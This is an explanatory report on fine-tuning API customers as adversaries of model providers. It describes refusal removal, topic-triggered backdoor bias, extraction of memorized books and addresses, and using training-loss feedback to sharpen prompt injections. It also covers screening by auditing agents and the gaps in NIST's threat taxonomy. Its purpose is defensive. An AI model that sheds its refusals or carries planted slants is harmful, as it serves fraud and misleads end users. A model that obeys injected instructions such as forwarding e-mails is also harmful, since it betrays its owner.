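# Fine-tuning API customers as adversaries: threat model, harms and provider screening

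## How customers train a hosted model

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished AI model to a narrower job. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces for a given input. Fine-tuning can adjust the model to answer in a company's house style, for example, or to sort insurance claims into that company's own categories. Some AI companies sell fine-tuning on models whose weights they keep secret. The seller, or provider, owns the model, runs the training and hosts the result on its own machines. The customer submits training material through an online interface and can then use a private variant, the tuned model, but never receives its weights. Customers often build applications with the tuned model for other people, called end users.

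Before providers offer a model to customers, they train it to refuse to help with serious harm. "Safety behavior" mostly means these refusals. A customer who can retrain the model can weaken this behavior, deliberately or by accident, and can also plant behavior that nobody else knows about. Such a job may look like any other customer's from the outside, so this section starts with how an ordinary job works.

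### One job from start to finish

Suppose a firm that sells washing machines wants a model to answer warranty questions the way its best staff do. Employees collect old help desk exchanges, rewrite the poor answers and save all the exchanges in a text file with one conversation per line. Each line contains the customer's question and the firm's preferred reply, often preceded by a standing instruction to the model (the "system message").

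OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* says the training file must have at least 10 lines. It suggests starting with 50 good examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Microsoft runs a parallel service that hosts several of OpenAI's models on its own cloud. The manual for that service, *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, sets the same minimum of 10, which is only what the software needs to run. It warns that so few examples will not noticeably influence the model's responses, and recommends hundreds or thousands. That warning concerns ordinary aims such as tone and accuracy, and is not an estimate of how much data it takes to disturb safety behavior.

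The firm holds back some examples for testing and uploads the rest. Microsoft's service immediately checks that the file has the right format and text encoding and is under 512 MB. OpenAI checks the content separately, and only once a customer starts a job with the file. To start a job, the firm names the base model, the file and the training method. It can also set a few hyperparameters, the settings that govern a training run, or leave them at their defaults. The main ones are the number of epochs (full passes through the data), the batch size (how many examples go into each update) and a multiplier on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights.

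The job then waits in a queue and runs, in Microsoft's case for minutes to hours. Meanwhile, the firm can watch how closely the model's predictions match the example answers. After each epoch, or pass through the examples, OpenAI saves a full copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and it keeps the last three. It does this because a model trained for too many epochs begins to memorize its examples instead of learning the general pattern, so an earlier copy may serve the firm better. One job can therefore produce several usable models, and a provider has to check all of them.

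If the tuned model passes the provider's safety tests, the firm can use it. On OpenAI's platform, the model gets an ID, which the firm's software sends with each request in place of the base model's name. Microsoft requires a separate deployment step, and an employee with permission to train a model does not automatically have permission to deploy it. Microsoft charges by the hour for hosting and deletes a deployment after 15 days without requests, but the tuned model remains and the firm can deploy it again.

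Nobody outside the firm's account can call the new model. OpenAI promises business customers that only they can use their custom models. Microsoft makes the same commitment, encrypts tuned models in storage and lets the customer delete them at any time. An honest firm needs this privacy because its training data may contain trade secrets or personal details. But the privacy also means that only the provider, the customer and the customer's end users can notice when a tuned model misbehaves, since independent researchers and other customers have no access to it.

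A customer can also start a new job from a model it has already fine-tuned. The washing-machine firm, for example, might add dishwashers by training its existing variant further. A provider therefore cannot assume that every job starts from the provider's original model.

### What the customer submits

The warranty job used supervised fine-tuning, the default method, in which the customer supplies prompts together with the answers to imitate. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a prompt x and an example answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the weights to reduce

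loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the example answer, and each update makes that answer a little more probable. Over many examples, the model learns what the answers have in common. The file contains all of the target behavior in readable form, though a reader may not recognize it.

Preference tuning suits cases where a firm can more easily tell a better answer from a worse one than write an ideal answer. According to OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, each training example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a non-preferred answer. In OpenAI's illustration, a user asks how cold San Francisco is. The preferred answer describes the clouds and gives the day's temperatures, while the other says only that the city is not particularly cold. Training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely relative to the other,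 using the model's behavior before the job as the reference. The customer can choose a value between 0 and 2 for a setting named beta, which controls how closely the new model sticks to its old behavior. A higher value keeps the model closer to that behavior, and a lower value gives the customer's preferences more weight.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader instead of fixed answers. The grader is a scoring rule that turns any response into a number. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the platform has the model write several responses to each prompt, runs the grader on each one, and changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some graders compare text with a reference answer, some are code, and others are language models that follow the customer's scoring instructions.

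OpenAI's worked example trains a model to answer questions about a fictional company's security policy. The model must reply "yes", "no" or "needs review" and add an explanation. One grader scores the verdict 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. A second language model rates the explanation between 0 and 1, and the two scores count equally, so a correct verdict with an explanation rated 0.5 earns 0.75. Such a job can use up to 50,000 training prompts, and OpenAI keeps the three checkpoints that score highest on a separate validation set. The customer can also pause a job and use the unfinished model once it has passed safety screening.

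Reinforcement fine-tuning mostly strengthens what a model can already do some of the time, because if the model never succeeds at a task, none of its responses earn a reward. It can also strengthen unintended behavior, because the model may find responses that score well without doing what the customer meant.

For a reviewer, the important difference between supervised and reinforcement jobs is where the file stores the answer. Microsoft (2026) illustrates both formats with a question about the capital of France. In the supervised file, "Paris" is the assistant's reply. In the reinforcement file, the conversation ends with the user's question, and "Paris" is in a separate field used by the grader. A reviewer who reads only the prompts in a reinforcement job learns little about what the job rewards, so the grader needs the same scrutiny as the rest of the training material.

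### Adapters, and why customers can share a model

Giving every customer a private variant would be prohibitively expensive with the older technique of retraining every weight. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, has 175 billion weights, so one full copy takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A thousand customers would need a thousand copies, each occupying its own set of costly processors.

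The usual way out is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of additional numbers, the adapter, that sits beside them. Most of a language model's weights are arranged in large tables, or matrices, and each matrix W turns an input X into an output XW. With an adapter in place, as Zuo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, write it, the output becomes

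Y = XW + XAB

where W stays fixed and training touches only A and B. These two are long and thin. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers. With a rank of 16 (the width of A and the height of B), A and B together hold 320,000, about a third of one percent. Zuo and colleagues put the usual figure for a whole model at under 1%. On GPT-3 the inventors of the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training to a third, with results on par with full fine-tuning or better on the models they tried. At that ratio a customer's adapter shrinks from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes, in line with the "tens of MB" in the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*.

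Because W is the same for every customer, a server can hold one copy of the base model in memory and apply the calling customer's adapter. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes business deployments that run thousands of adapters on one shared base. Jobs can also share a base model during training. *LobRA* (Lin, Wang and Fu, 2025) describes a system that trains the adapters of many jobs together on a single unaltered base model. Microsoft states that it uses low-rank adaptation for its fine-tuning service, and Zuo and colleagues list Amazon and Google among the other large cloud companies that sell it.

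This design helps security. Customers' jobs do not change the shared weights, so one customer's job cannot spoil another's model, and deleting an adapter removes everything the job taught. However, freezing the base weights does not guarantee that the tuned model keeps its safety behavior. Its responses depend on the sum of W and AB, and AB can offset what W contributes. An adapter's small storage size does not indicate how much it can change the model's behavior.

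### Where the safety behavior comes from

Developers first pre-train a large language model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, including a harmful one, but it does not reliably follow or decline instructions. Developers train it to do both in a second phase, post-training, which starts with supervised fine-tuning (Rijo, 2026, *Supervised fine-tuning*). In this step, the model learns from the developer's example conversations, which include dangerous requests answered with refusals. The examples also need to include helpful answers to harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, or the model would learn to refuse far too much.

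Further rounds of training use preferences and rewards. Human raters, or other models following written rules, judge which of several responses is best, and training makes responses like it more likely. Refusing a bomb-making request ranks above complying with it, and a polite refusal may rank above a lecture. After enough rounds, the model refuses harmful requests that were not in its training data, though never with complete reliability.

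Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests with the same methods that customers later use to fine-tune it. The developer has more data, more computing power and more rounds of training, but both make some responses more probable and others less. Refusals depend on weights that also affect grammar, arithmetic and tone, so a provider cannot lock them separately. A washing-machine firm that fine-tunes the model on warranty questions can therefore alter its refusals, even if the training file never mentions anything dangerous.

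The provider does not normally repeat its safety training after the customer's training. OpenAI's manuals describe testing the tuned model and blocking it if it fails. The customer then learns which categories of harm caused the failure and may try again with better data. Microsoft's service likewise ends by judging the model deployable or not. Neither procedure includes further safety training by the provider, which would add cost to every job and might undo part of what the customer paid for. Providers do keep some protection outside the weights. Microsoft, for example, runs its content filters on the prompts and responses of both base and tuned models, and a training job does not alter those filters.

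### Who controls what

A provider has more control over the training of a closed model than over that of an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Whoever trains an open-weight model on their own machines chooses the data, the method and every setting, and no provider checks any of it.

Hosted training of open-weight models, such as Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, falls between the two. The customer writes the training loop and loss function, Thinking Machines Lab runs the computation on its processors, and the customer can download the trained weights and use them elsewhere. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), Tinker offered models with up to a trillion weights by October 2026.

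| | Closed model, provider's service | Open-weight model, hosted training as on Tinker | Open-weight model, own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Customer | Customer | Trainer |
| Grader | Customer, within the types the provider supports | Customer | Trainer |
| Hyperparameters | Customer sets a few, provider the rest | Customer | Trainer |
| Optimizer and training code | Provider | Customer writes the loop, host runs the computation | Trainer |
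| Base weights | Provider, secret | Public | Public |
| Tuned weights | Provider keeps them | Customer can download them | Trainer |
| Checks on data and tuned model | Provider | Host, while the work stays on its machines | Trainer, if anyone |
| Hosting in use | Provider | Host, or wherever the customer takes the weights | Trainer |
| Later prompts | Customer and end users | Customer and end users | Trainer and end users |

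A provider can keep control of a tuned model even if the base model's weights are open. Microsoft's fine-tuning service offers a few open-weight models alongside OpenAI's closed ones, and under the terms in Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, a customer who tunes a model in the pay-as-you-go service cannot download the result. Microsoft can therefore test the tuned model, filter its output and shut it off, much as it can with a closed model. But if Microsoft refuses the job, the customer can download the same open weights and run the same training elsewhere. The customer can't do this with a closed model, so a provider's refusal prevents the tuning.

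## Why a fine-tuning customer breaks the usual threat model

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can access and what they want. Engineers need one before they choose defenses, because a defense that stops one kind of attacker may not work against another. Research on machine learning security has mostly assumed that one organization builds and runs the model while attackers work from outside, but a fine-tuning customer is an outsider who decides what the model learns.

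### The closed pipeline

To build a spam filter, a mail company collects messages, labels each one as spam or not, trains the filter, measures its accuracy on messages it held back, and installs it. The company controls everything in this process except the messages that spammers send. A spammer can try to poison the filter by sending messages that the company will collect and learn from. If that fails, the spammer can attempt evasion, which means rewording messages until they pass the finished filter.

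In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out the standard vocabulary for such attacks. They trace the first poisoning attacks to systems of this sort, a computer worm detector in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008. They describe a data poisoner as someone who controls "a subset of the training data".

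This kind of outsider can also attack language models. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a company that collects training examples from the public. The attacker contributes a small fraction of these examples and sees only the text the finished model produces. The attacker knows roughly what the model is for, but not which base model the company uses, and may have to practice on a substitute.

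*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the pipeline into eight roles: data owner, data provider, code provider, model provider, model trainer, model owner, service provider and client. People who supply data, code or models, or who run the training, can poison the result. The client sends inputs to the finished service and can attack only at that stage, for instance by evasion or by copying the model through repeated queries.

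### The assumptions that fail

This picture depends on the trainer being trustworthy. The mail company both chooses the training data and runs the training, so there is only one party to trust. With a fine-tuning service, the provider runs the training honestly, but the customer supplies the data and may want the opposite of what the provider wants. The training works as well on a malicious file as on a set of warranty questions.

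A defender in the closed pipeline can also assume that most of the data is clean. The defender can then search for examples that don't fit the rest, and hope that the clean majority outweighs any bad examples the search misses. A fine-tuning customer, however, supplies the whole file. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defense for models that write code, therefore allows for a submission in which every example is harmful and an honest one would be the outlier.

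The mail company tests its filter on messages like those its users receive, so broad damage from poisoning shows up as lower accuracy. In a fine-tuning job, the customer usually supplies the validation examples too. These measure progress toward the customer's own goal, so a good score is no evidence that the model is safe. The provider has to run its own safety tests, and those can miss the problem. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) found that some maliciously tuned models look relatively safe on a standard set of harmful requests.

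Finally, developers have treated safety training as the last step that changes the weights. If it is, safety tests of the finished model apply to the model people will use. A customer's fine-tuning job changes the weights again, so the provider's test results for the base model do not apply to the tuned one. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers may target safety training to "recover or re-enable potentially harmful capabilities". If the model learned a dangerous capability in pre-training and safety training only discouraged its use, the customer does not have to teach it to the model.

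The usual threat model still holds for the code, the processors and the base weights. The provider still controls these, and most of its advantages over a malicious customer come from that control.

### How NIST classifies the customer

In NIST's classification for generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four capabilities that an attacker may have. Training data control lets the attacker insert or change training examples. Query access lets them send inputs to a deployed model and read its outputs. Resource control lets them alter documents and web pages that the model reads while it works. Model control lets them change the model's weights, and the examples given are "public fine-tuning APIs or openly accessible model weights". (An API is an interface through which one program uses another.) The classification thus puts a fine-tuning customer in the same group as someone who has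 downloaded the model.

The taxonomy also sorts attacks by goal. Three goals come from older security work: making a system unavailable, making it perform wrongly, and extracting private information. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add "misuse enablement", in which the attacker deliberately gets around the owner's technical restrictions on the system's use, such as refusals. The new category was necessary because a model stripped of its refusals may still be available, give its user exactly the answer they wanted, and leak no private information.

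NIST calls the attack that uses model control to reach this goal "fine-tuning circumvention". Its glossary defines the term as fine-tuning that removes refusals or other safety measures built into the model. The taxonomy offers providers little beyond that definition. Its index lists only prompt injection under misuse, and its chapters on attacks and mitigations cover the supply chain, prompting and agents, with none devoted to fine-tuning circumvention.

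### Between data control and model control

"Model control" overstates what most customers have. On a closed service, the provider's software computes every update to the weights, so customers can't edit them directly as someone who holds the weights can.

Much of the research on defenses relies on this difference. The threat model in *Antibody* (2026) gives the provider full control over the fine-tuning process and limits the attacker to submitting a dataset. Tian and colleagues have the provider add its own safety objective to the customer's training run. Defenses of this type would be useless against someone who trains downloaded weights, because the provider would have no control over the training.

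Training data control, on the other hand, understates what a customer can do. The main text of the NIST taxonomy limits it to a subset of the data, although the glossary extends it to "some or all". Even the wider definition omits the customer's ability to choose the starting model, adjust some settings, pick among the saved checkpoints and use the result. A customer can also inspect the tuned model and submit a revised job the same day, whereas a poisoner who contributes to someone else's dataset may never learn whether the examples had any effect.

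A supervised fine-tuning job with default settings gives the customer something closer to data control than model control. Reinforcement fine-tuning moves the customer closer to model control, because the customer also supplies the grader. NIST's label of "model control" fits well on a service like Tinker, where customers can download the weights.

Providers can make attacks harder by limiting what the fine-tuning interface accepts and reveals. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) reports that Google narrowed the range of training settings after researchers showed that its interface leaked information useful to attackers. The restriction also made the service less useful to honest developers.

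NIST's placement makes sense for estimating the worst outcome, since the customer may end up with a model that behaves as if they had changed its weights directly. It is misleading for choosing defenses, because it implies that the provider has already lost control of training.

### The problem stated formally

Egler and colleagues give the clearest statement of the problem. Call the base model M and the customer's training set D. The provider trains M on D and obtains the tuned model:

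M_D = Train(M, D)

The customer chooses the training data D and then sends prompts to the fine-tuned model M_D. A malicious customer succeeds if M_D gives harmful help on the prompts they have in mind, Q. The provider does not know Q, so it can test M_D on hundreds of dangerous questions and still miss any that would reveal the change in the model's behavior. But the provider can read D, which may indicate what kind of prompt the training prepares the model for.

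The provider sees D, M and M_D, and has to decide whether to release M_D:

Decision(D, M, M_D) → release or block

In the system that Egler and colleagues built, an auditing agent (a language model with tools for investigating fine-tuning jobs) gives each job a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider sets a threshold, and any job that scores at or above it counts as adversarial. A lower threshold catches more malicious jobs but also flags more harmless ones.

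The provider must not disrupt legitimate use. Otherwise, it could trivially avoid releasing a harmful model by blocking every job. Egler and colleagues make one exception, allowing the provider to block honest jobs that accidentally damage safety behavior, so a blocked job does not prove that the customer meant harm.

Egler and colleagues adapted their method from an exercise at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which investigators looked for a hidden objective in a model. Those investigators could assume there was something to find, but a provider reviewing a fine-tuning job cannot, and many of the odd features it finds will have innocent explanations. However, the provider can ask M and M_D the same question and compare their answers.

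Li and colleagues rank defenders by how much of the model they can inspect, from the full weights to only its text output, and note that weaker access usually limits detection. The provider of a closed model has the strongest access because it holds the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model.

Real services complicate the formal statement in several ways:

- Egler and colleagues assume that M is harmless. When a customer starts a new job from an earlier tuned model, M is partly the customer's own work. The provider then needs to compare M_D with its original model, and to review the data from all the jobs together.
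- Their experiments cover supervised fine-tuning. For a reinforcement job, D has to include the grader.
- In their threat model, the adversary is the one who queries M_D. A customer who plants behavior to use against end users wins on prompts that other people write, and needs a different test.

Many papers on defenses instead define the problem by the proportion of harmful examples in the customer's data. In *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026), a share p of the examples pairs harmful questions with harmful answers, and the rest are harmless. The provider does not know p, which can be anything from 0 to 1. It has its own reference data of 5,000 harmful questions, each with both a harmful answer and a refusal, and 5,000 harmless questions with helpful answers. The setup assumes that the customer's harmful questions differ in kind from the provider's, so the provider cannot simply look for matches.

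*Surgery* (2026) goes further and treats the harmful and harmless examples as inseparable. The provider trains on all of them, aiming for a model that does the customer's task and still refuses dangerous requests. Egler and colleagues instead use an auditor that judges the result of training without changing the training itself.

The proportion p is convenient because an experimenter can vary it and plot the results, but using it means treating each example as either harmful or harmless on its own. Egler and colleagues tested malicious training sets whose examples individually pass as harmless, so p would be at or near zero. A defense that works for every value of p tested may therefore still fail against such a training set.

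### The customer beside other attackers

| | Data poisoner | Prompt-only attacker | Fine-tuning customer | Holder of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Part of someone else's training data | Inputs and outputs of the finished model | The whole training file or grader, some settings, then inputs and outputs | Weights, data, training code, inputs and outputs |
| Cost | Getting examples into a collection that others control | Queries, and fresh effort when an approach stops working | An account, training fees and usage fees | Computing power and the skill to run training |
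| What the provider can see | A few examples among many, often of unknown origin | The account's prompts and responses | The file, the settings, the tuned model, and later prompts and responses | Nothing after the download |
| Reversibility | Poor once the model has learned from the data | Good, since the weights never change | Good for the model, which the provider can disable | None, since nobody can recall the copies |

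A fine-tuning customer gives the provider more evidence than any other attacker does. The customer's file arrives in one piece from a paying account, whereas a poisoner's examples may be scattered through a huge collection. The provider can keep the file and examine it again when a better detector is available, as far as its privacy commitments allow.

A malicious fine-tune is also much cheaper to undo than ordinary poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues describe exact removal of training records as retraining the model from scratch or from a saved checkpoint, which would be extremely expensive for a large shared model. A provider that uses adapters only has to delete the customer's adapter. But it can't retract answers the customer has already received, so the time between release and detection matters.

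A malicious customer might accept this exposure because tuned weights keep their new behavior until someone deletes them. An attacker who relies on prompts has to get around the model's refusals in every new conversation, and the provider may block the method that worked at any time.

A careful attacker would download an open-weight model whenever one is good enough, because the provider of a closed service couldn't observe what they did with it. A closed service attracts such attackers to the extent that its model can do things open models can't. The risk therefore depends partly on what other developers have released, and a provider should reassess it as open models improve.

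### When the poisoner owns the poisoned model

Poisoning normally has a victim who wants the model to work. A mail company, for example, loses customers if its filter lets spam through, so it has reason to investigate complaints. A malicious fine-tuning customer poisons the model but is also the person the provider made it for. This customer wants the model to answer dangerous questions and won't report it for doing so, so the provider is the only party they need to deceive.

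Duddu and colleagues collected 28 papers on what they call train-test collusion, in which one adversary poisons a model so that another can attack it more effectively once it is in use. These adversaries have to coordinate, for example by selling each other information or sharing costs. A malicious fine-tuning customer both poisons the model and attacks it, and so doesn't need to coordinate with anyone.

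In a backdoor attack, a trigger switches on hidden behavior. Vassilev and colleagues observe in their survey of attacks on predictive systems that only backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the inputs at test time. Both are hard for an outsider to get, but every fine-tuning customer has them as part of the normal service.

The provider may have to answer for behavior that the customer designed and wanted. The provider owns the weights and set the restrictions that the customer removes, so under NIST's definition of misuse, the customer has abused the provider's system. *Surgery* assigns the provider complete responsibility for safety because the tuned model runs on the provider's machines, and mentions legal liability if harmful outputs get through.

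### How surveys from 2026 define the role

The surveys have not settled on a definition. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies attacks by whether they start from data or a model and whether they affect data or a model. It places harmful fine-tuning among attacks that use data to affect a model, along with poisoning and jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's refusals). It describes both poisoning and harmful fine-tuning as injecting malicious samples into a training pipeline. That wording suits an outsider, but a customer doesn't need to inject anything because the service invites customers to supply the data.

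Li and colleagues draw a sharper line. They define a fine-tuning attack as manipulation of the data, weight changes, adapters or training interface that pushes a model outside its expected safety limits, and they separate attackers by access:

- a person who can insert examples into the training data,
- a person who can read and change the weights,
- a person who publishes a malicious adapter for others to download,
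- a person who can only upload data to a fine-tuning service and observe the outputs.

The last of these is the customer of a closed service. Li and colleagues also note that research most often assumes an attacker who inserts examples into a dataset. A provider should therefore check which attacker a study assumed before relying on its results, since a defense against a few bad examples may work only if most of the data is clean, which is not true of a malicious customer's file.

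*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists a "fine-tuning/adaptation adversary" separately from people who only send prompts, people who corrupt training collections, supply-chain attackers and insiders. This adversary can provide training data, adapters or model updates, and may weaken safety behavior or plant hidden triggers. The category also covers people who distribute adapters, so some of the recommended defenses suit a hosted fine-tuning service better than others. Safety tests after every update and restrictions on the fine-tuning interface apply directly. Signed updates help little, because a signature shows that a file came from an authorized source, and the customer is already authorized.

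Duddu and colleagues define eight roles, none of which is a fine-tuning customer, although their scheme allows for new roles. In a closed service, the existing roles divide fairly cleanly between customer and provider. The customer is the data owner, the data provider and the client. The provider supplies the code and the base model, runs the training and operates the service. The remaining role, model owner, is shared. In the scheme, the model owner evaluates the trained model before handing it over for deployment, but the provider of a fine-tuning service cannot leave that evaluation to the customer.

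## What a malicious customer can damage, and who is harmed

A provider that treats some customers as possible adversaries needs to work out what they want. Li and colleagues list five aims in their survey: making planted behavior appear when triggered, hiding it, making it last, breaking the model's safety limits, and carrying the effect over to other languages, tasks or models. Most of these aims describe how well an attack works rather than whom it harms. Vassilev and colleagues classify the extraction of memorized data under privacy. That category fits the leak of a person's address, but extraction can also harm an author by leaking their novel, which is not a privacy harm.

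The inventory below starts from the customer's goal instead, because it determines who will use the tuned model. Those users are often the only people besides the provider who could notice that something is wrong.

| Customer's goal | Asset at risk | Victims | Does the customer use the tuned model? | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals for the customer's own misuse | Dangerous knowledge and skills that refusals guard | Outsiders, such as people the customer defrauds | Yes | The provider |
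| Plant hidden or biased behavior in an application | Honest answers and trust in the provider's name | End users, and people or firms the answers disparage | Mostly no, end users do | The provider, the customer's staff, and anyone who compares many answers |
| Recover text the base model memorized | Personal data and copyrighted works | People named in the text, authors, the provider | Yes | The provider |
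| Learn about the base model from training feedback | Details of the base model that the provider keeps secret | The provider, and other customers with their end users | Often nobody uses it | The provider, from patterns across jobs |

### Removing refusals for the customer's own use

A customer who wants help with fraud or malware both buys the tuned model and uses it. The victims are people outside the service, such as whoever pays a fake invoice. They may discover the fraud, but the invoice doesn't show which model wrote it, so they complain to a bank or the police rather than the provider. If the customer resells access, the buyers want the same kind of help and won't complain either. Only the provider can detect the misuse before the damage happens.

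A malicious fine-tuning job can unlock more harmful behavior than the customer intended. In the experiments behind *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, a 2024 policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo became more willing to help with bombs and malware, although no training example covered those tasks. The researchers concluded that the training had removed refusals broadly and uncovered behavior the model already had. A provider therefore can't judge a job's risk by the subject of its training file, and has to consider what the base model could help a criminal do in any field once it stops refusing.

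Stanford HAI also concludes that fine-tuning services bring closed models much closer to open ones in risk. This is true of what the tuned model will answer, but the provider of a closed model can still intervene afterwards.

### Planting behavior in an application for others

A malicious customer can tune a model to mislead the users of an application built on it. When users ask for a product comparison or a news summary, the model slants the answer, either always or only when a trigger appears. The customer may want to sell something, hurt a competitor or spread a political view. Users trust the application partly because they trust the company whose model it runs on, so the customer exploits the provider's reputation and puts it at risk.

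Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, studied a similar arrangement, in which the model's builder is the adversary and its users are the targets. Because a builder controls all the training data, they tested larger shares of altered examples than the 5% or less usual in earlier research. They also compared triggers based on particular words with triggers based on a topic, such as a politician or a company. With a topic trigger, users set off the planted behavior just by asking about the topic.

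Across more than 1,000 evaluations, both kinds of trigger worked and largely preserved the model's general performance. Topic triggers were generally better at producing negative bias, and neither kind was very effective at producing positive bias. A provider that tests only for suspicious praise of the customer's own products may therefore miss the easier attack, which is making the model criticize other companies' products.

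The users in that study can at least download the model and try to repair it. Both defenses that Das and colleagues tried could suppress the planted behavior, but each either substantially reduced general performance or required a lot of extra computation. One of them runs the suspect model beside a trusted model and replaces words to which the suspect model gives an unusually high probability. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger has to find a trusted model first, but a provider can use the base model it already has. The comparison will still be noisy, because legitimate fine-tuning also makes the customer's preferred wording more probable.

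End users of a hosted application can do none of this. They see one answer at a time, and a slanted answer may look like an ordinary opinion. The slant becomes visible when somebody compares many answers, as a journalist or the company that the model keeps disparaging might do. The customer's staff may notice too. Sometimes a single employee or an outside supplier of training data has planted the behavior, in which case the customer is also a victim and has good reason to help the provider investigate.

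### Recovering text the base model memorized

A base model's weights retain some of its training text, including long passages and facts about private people. Safety training makes the model less likely to recite this text, but does not erase it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. Their measure, coverage, is the share of a book's words that the model reproduces in runs of at least five matching words, counted over 100 responses to each prompt. Coverage reached 92% before post-training, fell to 10–25% after it, and rose to 50–80% after further fine-tuning.

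Research on hosted and open-weight models points the same way:

- Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *The Janus Interface*, found that about 70% of the addresses a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo gave for people in an archive of e-mails from the energy company Enron were correct, while prompting attacks on the untuned model recovered none.
- Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, found that tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 copied training text word for word in more than a fifth of their responses, compared with under 1% before tuning.
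- Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced as much as 85% to 90% of some copyrighted books after a job that would suit an ordinary writing assistant.
- Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, found that fine-tuning raised small open-weight models' recovery of private e-mail addresses by 6 to 21 percentage points, even when nobody supplied genuine private records.

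The people who wrote such text or are named in it have no dealings with the customer and never see the output. The results imply varying degrees of harm, however. The Enron archive is public, so Chen and colleagues exposed little that was new, but their result matters because a model may have learned less public records in the same way. Nasr and colleagues prompted their tuned models with random snippets of text and recovered only a handful of phone numbers and e-mail addresses. The person most at risk is probably someone whose name the customer already has.

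For books, the high coverage figures include many short matches. When Liu and colleagues tested authors other than the one whose books they had trained on, coverage averaged about 49%, and only 5.6% of the covered words were in runs longer than 50 words. But some books were copied at much greater length. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 69% of the children's novel *Coraline* in runs longer than 50 words, though before fine-tuning it never copied more than 26 words in a row from any book. The provider also faces legal risk, because US courts that accepted training on books as fair use gave weight to the lack of evidence of such copying. An honest customer who tunes a model to write fiction may also unknowingly publish someone else's sentences.

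The surest protection is a base model that never learned the text. Chen and colleagues recovered no Enron addresses from Meta's LLaMA-2, probably because Meta had tried to exclude websites containing a lot of personal information. In the *Sleeping Secrets* experiments, adapters raised recovery from 42% to 63% on a model that had seen the records but produced no gain on a matched model that had not. Leaving text out only helps with future models. For an existing model, a developer can try unlearning, which is further training meant to make the model lose particular information. One such method sharply weakened recovery.

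A provider can also restrict what the service returns. Li, Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the exact probabilities the model assigns to tokens, which an interface can withhold or round. Output filters help with well-known works. Google's service returned an empty response when Gemini began to recite some famous books, which lowered some of Gemini's scores in Liu and colleagues' tests. Such filters work less well for personal data, because they need something to compare the output with and no provider has a complete list of private addresses. Blocking all e-mail addresses would disrupt the many legitimate applications that have to print them.

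Chen and colleagues also recommend screening training files and restoring safety training after the job, although they expect the restoration to be expensive. Nasr and colleagues doubt that providers can close this route without significantly changing their fine-tuning interfaces.

### Learning about the base model from training feedback

Some customers may want only the loss that the provider reports during a job, not the tuned model. The loss shows how low a probability the model assigns to the example answers. Honest customers need it to see whether the training is working, but it also contains information about the base model. Several providers have stopped returning similar information with ordinary responses, or return only part of it, because attackers can use it to refine their prompts.

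Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, found that loss values from Google's fine-tuning service helped them write more effective prompt injections. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail. These attacks could harm other customers and their end users. For example, an e-mail assistant built on the same model might obey instructions hidden in a message and forward its owner's e-mails.

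The injections succeeded in 65% of trials on one Gemini model and 82% on another, compared with 28% and 43% for the plain versions. When the researchers replaced the loss values with random numbers, the same search still reached 44% and 61%, so the leak accounted for about 21 percentage points of the gain on each model. The injections also worked on other Gemini models, although on Gemini 2.0 Flash they did barely better than those made with random numbers.

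Testing the tuned model before release will not reveal this kind of attack, since the tuned model may be harmless. Labunets and colleagues say that a provider could not tell their fine-tuning jobs from legitimate ones. But each attack took about 90 jobs, so a provider that reviews the customer's whole account may see a long series of jobs whose models nobody calls.

Google responded in April 2025 by making the feedback less precise. It set a minimum learning rate to rule out jobs that barely change the model, because the loss reported in those jobs is close to the base model's own loss. It also set a minimum batch size of four, so customers could no longer match a reported value to a single example. If four examples have losses of 0.4, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, the customer sees only the average, 1.0.

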